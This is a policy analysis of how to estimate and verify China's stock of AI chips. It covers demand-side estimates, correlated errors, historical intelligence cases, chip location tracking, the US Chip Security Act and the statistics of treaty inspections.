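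1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve models are busy about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000.
2. Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. A training chip provides about 2,336 useful hours a year, so this takes another 128,000.
3. The two add up to about 558,000, which the author treats as the minimum China could have.
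4. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divides by 20%.

The total depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step, ranging from 1.9 million at 30% to 5.6 million at 10%. The author bases the 10–30% range on conversations and on what others commonly suggest, not on measurements. Many of the workload figures are also guesses. He assumes Chinese business use is 40% of the American level, and he is least confident in his estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

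The division also seems to count idle chips twice. The 20% is supposed to be the share of chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones, since the first step allowed for chips that are busy only 55% of the time. The number working is about 237,000 for inference and, averaged over a year, 34,000 for training. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million chips, half the published 2.8 million. The published figure would mean that under 10% of the fleet is working at any moment, just below the bottom of the estimate's own range.

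The demand-side and supply-side estimates use mostly independent inputs, because token counts and training runs depend little on chip sales. Combining the two ChinaTalk ranges would narrow the supply-side range of 1.8–4.8 million to about 1.9–4.0 million, but only if both were sound 90% ranges with unrelated errors. The demand-side range varies only one input, and correcting its last step could halve its central estimate. The match at 2.8 million is therefore mostly a coincidence and shouldn't be used to narrow the range. The demand-side method is better for setting a minimum, because if China's AI services clearly needed more computing than the supply estimate allowed, some chips would be missing from the count.

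### Errors that move together

The calculation for China assumed that the errors in its two parts were independent. That assumption matters even more when an estimate has many parts. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of chips at each of 100 data centres of equal size, with an error of about 30% at each. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total is uncertain by about 3%. If they all come from the same wrong assumption about power per chip, none cancel and the total is uncertain by 30%. Photographing another hundred sites would reduce the percentage error only if the errors were independent.

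Epoch AI's smuggling model splits 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on H20 sales, and links the estimates for these periods much as it does for sellers. A random shock raises or lowers all three estimates together. Epoch AI set the size of this shock so that the proportional uncertainty for 2025 matched that for 2024.

For the Chinese total, a correlation of 0.5 between the two parts would increase the standard deviation by about 11%. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be correct to add the low ends together and the high ends together, which gives a range of about 1.3 to 3.0 million. Some errors cancel instead. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be rented rather than smuggled, the estimate of smuggled chips would be too high and the estimate of rented chips too low, and these errors would cancel in a total that includes rented compute.

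When two estimates share a source of error, the comparison between them can also be more certain than either estimate. Epoch AI points out that two companies' ranges for Nvidia chips can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company has more, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. The same applies, in part, to countries. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than analysts think, both the American and the Chinese totals rise, and their ratio changes less than either total. A deal that limits one side to a fraction of the other's compute could therefore use less uncertain estimates than one with a fixed cap. But errors about Huawei or smuggling would still distort the ratio, because they affect almost entirely the Chinese total.

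### Deception and the estimator's own interests

A simulation assumes that errors are accidental, but a state or smuggler who wants to mislead will try to make every source wrong in the same direction. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly falsified documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An analyst who compared the paperwork with the audit would have found that they agreed, and might have counted them as two independent confirmations.

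Deception also makes the detection rate less reliable. Epoch AI's rate draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on concealment by a state. A government preparing to hide chips from a treaty could study published cases and avoid the methods that were detected, so the rate would be lowest when the hidden stock mattered most. Evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a working cooling system, deserves more weight than documents from the same period.

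Developers may skew their figures without breaking any law. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate raises DeepSeek's published training time by half, on the view that Chinese laboratories gain from appearing efficient and from needing few restricted chips. If that increase applies to the whole training estimate, it accounts for about 210,000 of the 2.8 million H100e.

Estimators also have interests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes Jensen Huang's claim that China is right behind the United States. Huang's company, Nvidia, would gain if Washington concluded that its export controls were failing and relaxed them. The Commerce Department, which runs those controls, published the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. The Institute for Progress, which has the highest recent total for China, wants the controls tightened. None of this shows that any of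 them adjusted a number, but readers should know which answer would suit each estimator.

An intelligence agency has reasons to estimate too high or too low. Missing a threat usually brings more blame than exaggerating one, which favours high estimates, but an agency whose government wants a deal may feel pressure to estimate low. Either bias is harmful once a deal exists. Suppose China has 1.6 million H100e. An agency that estimates 2.5 million will suspect China of hiding 900,000 even if it declares them all, and one that estimates 1.2 million would accept a declaration that left out 400,000.

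### How well have such estimates done before?

Only a track record can show whether an estimator's 90% ranges are sound. Public chip estimates are too recent to have one, and the little evidence so far isn't reassuring. Epoch AI's earlier article on Chinese compute put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands when discussing 2024. Its later study gives a median of 169,000 for that year, with a low end of 66,000. Two older cases offer a harder test because the true numbers eventually became known.

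**German tanks.** During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured and destroyed tanks. In the simplest version, the numbers start at 1 and run without gaps:

total made ≈ highest number seen + (highest number seen ÷ number of tanks seen) − 1

If ten tanks have been found and the highest serial number is 300, the estimate is 300 + 30 − 1 = 329. The 30 is added because the range of unseen numbers above the highest one should be about as long as the average gap between the numbers below it. In practice the analysts also used markings on gearboxes and other parts, and had to work out how each manufacturer numbered them. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the results with ordinary intelligence estimates and with German records found after the war.

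| Tanks made in | Serial-number estimate | Intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimates were wrong by 39%, 10% and 4%. The intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high.

For compute, this method would work best on Huawei, whose 2025 output was either 200,000 or 800,000 chips, depending on the source. If Ascend serial numbers ran in sequence, a random sample of 100 chips would be enough to estimate the total to within about 1%, though Huawei could easily prevent this by scrambling the numbers. Even a perfect count of Huawei's chips would leave most of the Chinese range in place, because the method measures production and the uncertainty is mainly about smuggling. Nvidia knows how many chips it made, but nobody outside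 China knows how many of them are there.

In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and those flights ended in May when the Soviets shot one down. The first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned its film that August. By June 1961 the joint estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and in September, after more satellite missions, it fell to 10 to 25. Later histories put the actual number of operational launchers at about four.

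The 1960 forecast was therefore at least 35 times too high, and its range was far too narrow, with a high end less than one and a half times the low end. The agencies had reasoned largely from what Soviet industry could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more American missiles, argued for higher numbers than Army and Navy intelligence did.

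Estimates of smuggled chips have a similar weakness, because their upper ends depend on how much undetected smuggling seems possible. In 1961 the photographs helped because the Soviet missile was so large that it needed a rail line and a conspicuous launch site. Once the satellites had searched the places where such sites might be, finding nothing was evidence that nothing was there. A satellite search of all of China could provide the same kind of evidence for data centres above about 10 MW, but not for smaller ones. A photograph of a launch site also came close to showing what mattered, but analysts looking at a photograph of a data centre have to guess which chips are inside.

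Both cases ended in overestimates, but hidden stocks can also be larger than they seem. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts made from 1962 onwards had mostly underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Lowering those forecasts to correct for the overestimate of 1960 would have made them less accurate.

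## How tracking new chips narrows the range

The ranges for China are wide mainly because analysts have to reconstruct sales and shipments that nobody recorded properly. A tracking system would avoid this for future chips by recording each one at the factory and confirming its location later. It would do little for chips already sold, which need other methods. But when a stock doubles or triples in a year, the older chips soon become a small part of it, so the percentage error in the total falls quickly even though the error in the number of chips does not.

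### Recording a chip from factory to data centre

No public system of this kind exists for AI chips. This outline combines powers from a pending US bill with Scher and Thiergart's proposal to locate each chip at one point in time and then keep it under observation.

Each chip needs an identity that is hard to remove. A printed serial number is weak evidence because it can be taken off. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. A cryptographic identity is much harder to transfer. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip and records a matching public key. The chip can sign messages with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check which chip signed them. Nvidia's processors already contain a suitable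 key, according to a security expert quoted in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

A designer could still leave some chips out of the registry, so inspectors would compare the registry with suppliers' records of the parts. Suppose Huawei's suppliers report 2 million usable dies and 8 million memory stacks, enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei registers only 900,000. Huawei would then have to show inspectors the other 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks, or prove that it scrapped them.

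The registry would list each chip's model, owner and location, and both buyer and seller would report every transfer. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the US Commerce Department keep such a record for exported chips, including each chip's current user. The department could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips.

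A front company can lie on a transfer report, just as it can on a customs form, so someone has to check later that the chips are where the registry lists them. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately, but only where the host country lets inspectors in.

Even an imperfect registry would greatly improve estimates of smuggling, because analysts could count the chips they were unable to locate instead of guessing what share of smuggling is detected. If the registry were complete and the location checks genuine, that count would be an upper limit on new smuggling.

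### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location can also be checked remotely. The main method uses "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known places, as Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling study, explained to Transformer.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the public key in the registry, which confirms which chip replied.
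4. The server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than this:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Several servers can repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Suppose the registry places a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the signal could make the round trip in that time only if the chip were within 600 km of Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take more than 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and at least 26 through optical fibre, which carries signals at about two thirds of that speed.

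The test can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away. A reply that took 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hong Kong or from one in Johor with a poor connection. The test also works badly near borders, since a server in Hong Kong could not distinguish a chip there from one in Shenzhen. A rough location is usually enough for counting national stocks, and a state may accept the test more readily because it does not reveal the exact building. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak inside data centres and are easy to fake.

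The cost seems small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works, estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million. It thinks the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy 300 to 500 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so some landmarks may not need new equipment.

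### When a chip does not reply

A chip that is switched off, broken, in storage or on a ship cannot reply. A smuggled chip probably won't either, because its new owner can keep it off any network that the landmark servers can reach. A missing reply is therefore not enough to tell whether a chip has been smuggled.

While the stock is growing quickly, it would be very common for chips not to reply for innocent reasons. If a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips delivered in the last three months make up about a fifth of it. Chips usually start operating about three months after they are sold, so about a fifth of registered chips might not reply at any moment because nobody has installed them yet. A system that relied only on timed replies could not get its error close to 2%.

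When a chip stops responding for a long time, the usual solution is to make its owner explain why. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The pattern of failures would also help, since a few scattered failures suggest broken hardware, but if thousands of one buyer's chips stop responding in the same week, that suggests diversion.

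If inspectors then chose 300 chips at random from a list of 100,000 silent ones and found all 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 on the list were missing.

That calculation fails if the owner knows in advance which chips the inspectors will choose or has time to bring in others. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the US bill mentions only "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspections are random or at very short notice. Rehman admits to having no legal background, but the objection seems right, and Commerce could fix the problem in the detailed rules. Timed replies from the chips would help between visits. The Malaysian broker's 2,400 H100s, for example, would all have stopped replying when they left for China.

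### What a stolen key would do

Joseph Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) includes among its reasons to reject chip tracking that smugglers could route location signals through proxy networks or disable them. If a signal were disabled, the chip's owner would have to explain why it stopped. An ordinary proxy would not help a smuggler when location is checked by timing the chip's replies, because the proxy adds delay and makes the chip seem farther away.

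A smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could still beat the test by having a cheap computer in Malaysia sign replies for the chip while it ran in China. The registry would look normal. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem with remote location checks.

The damage would depend on how hard it was to extract each key. If extracting a key meant opening the chip in a laboratory, someone diverting 10,000 chips would have to do it 10,000 times. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation would be far worse, because one attack would work on every chip. Inspectors therefore need to visit some chips that reply normally, as well as those that don't reply.

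Scher and Thiergart think remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering, or a second, secure processor installed beside each existing chip. They are considering an attack by a government, which would have much better laboratories than a smuggling ring. A system good enough to enforce export controls may therefore be too weak for an agreement between rival states.

### The US Chip Security Act

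The Chip Security Act would be the first US law to require checks of this kind, and in early December 2026 it was close to passing. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

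Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations. They said the text had changed little. Both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

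The bill has become slower and more flexible since its introduction. The original Senate text, on the U.S. Congress website, required location verification within 180 days. The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 gives Commerce 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all its chips
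- timed replies to landmark servers
- another method that gives similar confidence

The department could require different methods for different regions and companies. The text does not direct it to require a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needs new hardware, though protecting the keys better may require new hardware.

The bill would help the US government count American chips abroad, but it would help much less with estimating a country's total stock. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, so the Chinese government would learn almost nothing about the US stock. It would not cover Huawei's chips either. If the bill became law in December 2026, the final rule would not be due until the end of 2027, and Nvidia would have exported millions more chips by then.

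Nvidia has started tracking chips on its own. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the software also confirms the chip's identity cryptographically. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia estimates location from network delays.

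The software covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Until recently it was entirely voluntary, so smugglers could decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The new requirement partly fixes this, but Nvidia has not announced a deadline or any penalties.

### The main objections

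The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a joint letter, CCIA, SIA, TechNet and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have government and industry experts evaluate the technology before requiring it.

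Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but its engineers may not share the association's doubts about whether chip tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already work on H100s. It complains that the trade associations want the system proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it, which would be impossible.

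The prototypes and Nvidia's recent announcement are strong evidence that tracking is feasible. It is fair to call it untested, though, since nobody has published the rate of false alarms across a million chips. Introducing tracking gradually would provide that rate, which estimators need anyway.

Security experts also worry that tracking could add new weaknesses to chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, a US encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994. The comparison would be a strong argument against a kill switch but is weaker against timed replies, which require a signature and no access to the data on the chip. Timed replies could still introduce flaws, because any new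 software can contain mistakes.

Another concern, raised in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its processors. If buyers switched to Huawei, the estimates would also get worse, because unregistered chips would replace registered ones.

Hoefer also points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it, so tracking would not show how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would let Commerce regulate such rentals.

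The sponsors concede in a letter from Senator Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". The system can still be used to estimate a stock if its error rate is small and reasonably well known.

### How the percentage error falls

The effect on a national estimate depends on three numbers:

- e0 is the percentage error in the stock when tracking begins.
- et is the percentage error for chips added afterwards.
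- g is the factor by which the stock grows each year.

After t years the stock is g^t times its original size. The old chips make up 1/g^t of it, and tracked chips make up the rest. If both errors go in the same direction, which is the worst case, the error in the total is:

percentage error after t years = e0/g^t + et(1 − 1/g^t)

This example uses 35% for e0 and 2% for et. The 35% is roughly half the width of the simulated range for China at the end of 2025 (1.45 to 2.8 million H100e), divided by the median of 1.9 million. The 2% is an assumption, because no tracking system has yet produced a measured error. With a growth factor of 2.5, the error after one year is 35% ÷ 2.5 + 2% × 0.6, or about 15%.

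| Years of tracking | g = 2.5 | g = 1.9 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| 2 | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% | 12% |

The first column fits the world as a whole. The global stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's latest figures.

China's stock appears to be growing more slowly than the world's. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies about 3.6 million H100e in China, probably by the end of 2026, which is 1.9 times the median for a year earlier. Growth could slow further, to about 1.4-fold a year from 2026, if China quadruples its AI computing capacity by 2030, as ServerNews reported it expects to. An analyst who applied the world's growth rate to China would therefore overestimate how quickly the range narrows.

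The assumed 2% is probably the more optimistic input, because it requires China to register Huawei's chips and let outsiders check them. Suppose instead that tracking covers only American designs, that these make up half of China's new chips, and that the estimate for the other half is off by 20%. The error on new chips would be about 11%. At a growth factor of 1.9, the total error would be about 14% after three years, twice the figure in the table, and could never fall below 11%.

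### Why the error in chips keeps growing

A falling percentage can give the impression that fewer chips are unaccounted for. With the same illustrative inputs and a growth factor of 2.5, the opposite happens:

| Years of tracking | Stock, million H100e | Error on old chips | Error on tracked chips | Total error, million H100e | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 35% |
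| 1 | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 15% |
| 2 | 11.9 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 3 | 29.7 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 4% |

Tracking doesn't change the error on the old chips, and the 2% error on new chips becomes large as their number grows. By the third year, the two errors are almost equal. Reducing the error on new chips, et, from 2% to 1% would then remove about 280,000 H100e of uncertainty.

The total assumes that both errors are in the same direction. If they were independent, the combined error in the third year would be about 870,000 H100e, still larger than at the start. But the starting range is lopsided, with its upper end 0.9 million above the median, so in the worst case the stock after three years could be almost 1.5 million H100e larger than estimated.

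Delay also makes the error larger, because every restricted chip that goes missing before the registry starts adds to the old stock, and tracking new chips cannot correct estimates of that stock. If tracking began at the end of 2026, with 3.6 million H100e in China and the same 35% error, the uncertainty about old chips would be about 1.3 million H100e, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

### Retirement of old chips and the effect of a cap

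Old chips eventually break or become too expensive to run. If a fraction d of the pre-tracking chips is retired each year, the formula becomes:

percentage error after t years = e0((1 − d)/g)^t + et(1 − ((1 − d)/g)^t)

If d were 20%, again only for illustration, about half of the old chips would be gone after three years. At a growth factor of 2.5, the total error would then be about 3% instead of 4%, or 0.9 million H100e instead of 1.2 million.

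This assumes that hidden chips are retired as fast as the others, which may be wrong. Companies retire chips when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A state hiding chips from an agreement cannot replace them as easily and might run them until they fail. It could also report a chip as scrapped and move it to a secret site. An estimator should therefore count a retirement only if inspectors saw the chip destroyed or other good evidence shows that it no longer works.

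A cap on growth would stop most of the narrowing. If an agreement froze China's stock at 1.9 million H100e on the day tracking began, g would equal 1, and with no retirements the error would stay at 35% indefinitely. If China replaced 20% of the old chips with tracked ones each year, the error would still be about 19% after three years. A freeze would probably also slow retirements, because old chips outside the declared stock would be harder to replace.

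In the fast-growth example, waiting three years before freezing the stock would reduce the percentage error from 35% to 4% but increase the absolute uncertainty from 0.67 million to 1.2 million H100e. This is because the stock would grow from 1.9 million to about 30 million H100e in that time.

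## Accounting for chips made before tracking began

Even perfect tracking of new chips would leave the error on those already sold unchanged, at 0.67 million H100e in the example above. The total error cannot fall below this amount until the old chips wear out or better evidence about them becomes available. Halving the error on the old chips would cut the total error in the third year from 1.22 million to about 0.89 million H100e. Under a freeze on the stock, it would cut the percentage error from 35% to about 18%.

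*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for finding existing chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The draft treaty would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100e. That is much stricter than a count of national stocks needs, but the methods would be the same. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that existing chips "would be a challenge", though inspectors could perhaps confirm the location and owner of many of them after the fact.

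### Declarations

Each state would start by listing its chips. In Scher and colleagues' plan, anyone with a cluster above the threshold would report it to their own government, which would share the list with the other parties. Aarne and Petrie (2025) call this a census in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They suggest a low threshold, because a registry costs little to run and would make it easier to supervise small clusters later if they turned out to matter.

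The table lists the largest clusters first. The last column shows how long each cluster would need for a training run of 10^24 operations. The draft treaty prohibits larger runs.

| Cluster size, H100e | Monitoring begins by | Time to reach the prohibited size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | about a day |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues expect most chips to enter the registry quickly, because a small number of sites hold most of them. The Day 1 deadline looks very ambitious. It assumes that governments have already been watching their larger clusters, and that inspectors can reach the big data centres before anyone moves chips out.

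A confirmed declaration would raise the bottom of the range without lowering the top. Suppose China had declared 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 and inspectors had found all of them. The bottom of the range would have risen from 1.45 million to 1.8 million. The top would have stayed near 2.8 million, because finding the declared chips would not show whether China had left others off the list.

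Nuclear inspectors call these two questions correctness (is everything on the list there?) and completeness (does the list include everything?). Demetrius Perricos, an inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that Iraq and North Korea had convinced the agency that "correctness is not good enough". The rest of the procedure mostly addresses completeness.

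### Matching the list with sales records

Inspectors would next compare the declaration with what makers sold and customers bought:

unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips proven destroyed − chips found

ChinaTalk estimates, for example, that China bought 1,495,000 H20s, a modelled figure that Nvidia's invoices could replace with an exact one. If China declared a stock of 1,400,000 and proved that it had scrapped 45,000, it would have 50,000 left to explain, or about 7,500 H100e.

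Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They argue that even secret government programmes probably bought chips through traceable suppliers at some point. To protect commercial secrets, foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it.

Smuggled chips are harder to reconcile because the seller's records list a buyer in another country. But if China declared them with their serial numbers, Nvidia could look up who first bought each one. Investigators could then ask that buyer about the rest of its purchases. Enough of these matches would also let analysts measure the detection rate, which they now have to assume when estimating smuggling.

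If China left the smuggled chips out, investigators would have to detect them as a gap in everyone else's records, which requires great accuracy. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 2% error in the worldwide reconciliation would be 400,000 H100e, more than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling.

Most records of Huawei's chips are in China, where the government could have them altered. TSMC and Samsung hold records of the dies and memory that came from abroad, but there is no such outside check on SMIC's production. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing companies' cash flows as well. A company can forge its accounts, but they have to match its suppliers' and customers' records, and each additional person involved could reveal the forgery.

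### Counting chips at declared sites

Satellite images don't show which chips a building holds, but an on-site inspection can. An inspector can identify the chip model in a sample of racks, check serial numbers against the declaration, and have chips with a cryptographic identity sign a message.

Inspectors have to make sure a state doesn't show them the same chips twice. They could visit several sites on the same day, or leave cameras and seals behind. They should also compare each building with its plans. The IAEA does this while nuclear plants are under construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres.

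Small sites would take up most of the inspectors' time, so Scher and colleagues propose moving clusters of under 1,000 H100e into a smaller number of monitored buildings. International inspectors would accompany the major transfers. Data centres above 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are.

These counts work even if the state is dishonest, as long as it grants access. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, other states may treat a refusal of access as a sign of a violation. A deal on chips would need a similar rule.

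### Looking for undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors for clusters of different sizes. The ratings are their judgement, since nobody has tested most of these methods on hidden chips. The last column draws on Baker and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten, and some inference.

| Method | Cluster sizes rated "very useful", H100e | What it needs from the inspected state |
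|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | 16 and up | Honesty |
| Supply records | 16 and up | Genuine records, where they are held in that country |
| Inspections | 100 and up | Access to buildings |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and up | Nothing for satellites, airspace for aircraft |
| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 and up | Help from utilities |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 10,000 | Nothing |
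| Whistleblowers | 16 and up | Nothing, but its cooperation helps |
| Interviews and human intelligence | None ("somewhat useful" at all sizes) | Access to staff for interviews, nothing for spying |

Inspectors can use electricity data to list the sites that might hide a large data centre, and the list can be short enough for them to visit every one. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, for example, because a smelter uses enough power to disguise a large data centre. Monitoring the black market would include watching repair shops, which a hidden site may need once its chips begin to fail.

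Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. A whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose, while an employee being interviewed may reveal one by accident, because people who have agreed on a lie can contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit sources without the other state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

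A state can weaken all three layers by using a few carefully chosen people and watching them closely, so together the layers may add less confidence than they would if they worked independently. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that all three would fail would be 12.5%. If the same secrecy defeated all of them, that chance could be close to 50%. The 50% chance for each layer is only an illustration, because Baker and colleagues describe each layer's effectiveness as unclear. They also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, though people would probably still build and maintain the data centre.

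### How many inspections are enough?

Suppose inspectors have a long list of buildings that might contain AI chips, and 1% of them hold undeclared ones. A visit to a random building has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that n visits all find nothing is 0.99^n. To bring that down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If 1% of sites have hidden chips, inspectors need 299 random inspections to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites. Dividing 3 by the share of sites with hidden chips gives the approximate number of inspections needed for a 95% chance. If the share is 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

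This assumes that inspectors always recognise the chips when they enter the right building. If they missed a hidden room one time in five, they would need 373 visits.

The number also depends on how the state spreads its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100e. Suppose one country has 10,000 candidate buildings and hides 100,000 H100e among them.

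| Hidden sites | Share of candidates | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 H100e | 0.01% | 9,500 |
| 20 sites of 5,000 H100e | 0.2% | about 1,390 |
| 100 sites of 1,000 H100e | 1% | about 294 |

(The last figure is slightly below 299 because inspectors cross each building off a finite list.)

A state hiding chips would probably do best to spread them across a moderate number of medium-sized sites, each too small to stand out in a satellite image. Random visits are very unlikely to find a single very large site, but satellites usually can. If the state used many small sites instead, satellites would miss them, but random visits would find some.

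In practice, inspectors would use tips, images and power records to choose where to go. If this raised the share of hidden sites on their list from 1% to 10%, they would need only 29 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, that figure assumes the list includes the hidden sites. If there were only a 60% chance that it did, the overall chance would fall to 57%. Inspectors would also learn little about the buildings they left out if a targeted search found nothing, whereas a random sample supports a conclusion about all the candidates. They should therefore keep some visits random even when they have good leads.

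Neither kind of search can prove there are no hidden chips. After 299 random visits that found nothing, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the candidate buildings held undeclared chips. But if there were 10,000 candidate buildings, nearly 100 could still hold undeclared chips, for a total of almost 500,000 H100e at 5,000 per building. If only 0.1% of the buildings held undeclared chips, 299 visits would miss all of them 74% of the time.

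The visits would still be worthwhile. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the state was hiding chips at 1% of the sites, and an 80% chance that it was hiding none, should lower the 20% to about 1%:

(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

More visits would reduce this further, but never to zero. The sample also covers only buildings on the list, so it would miss a new bunker or a factory that nobody thought to include.

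### Buy-backs, amnesties and rewards

Some owners may hide chips on their own initiative, without government orders, because they fear losing them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy these chips, or let owners keep them and continue permitted work in a monitored building, perhaps with cheap electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them for secret use. Aarne and Petrie hope governments could recall some older chips and fit them with hardware that enforces an agreement's rules.

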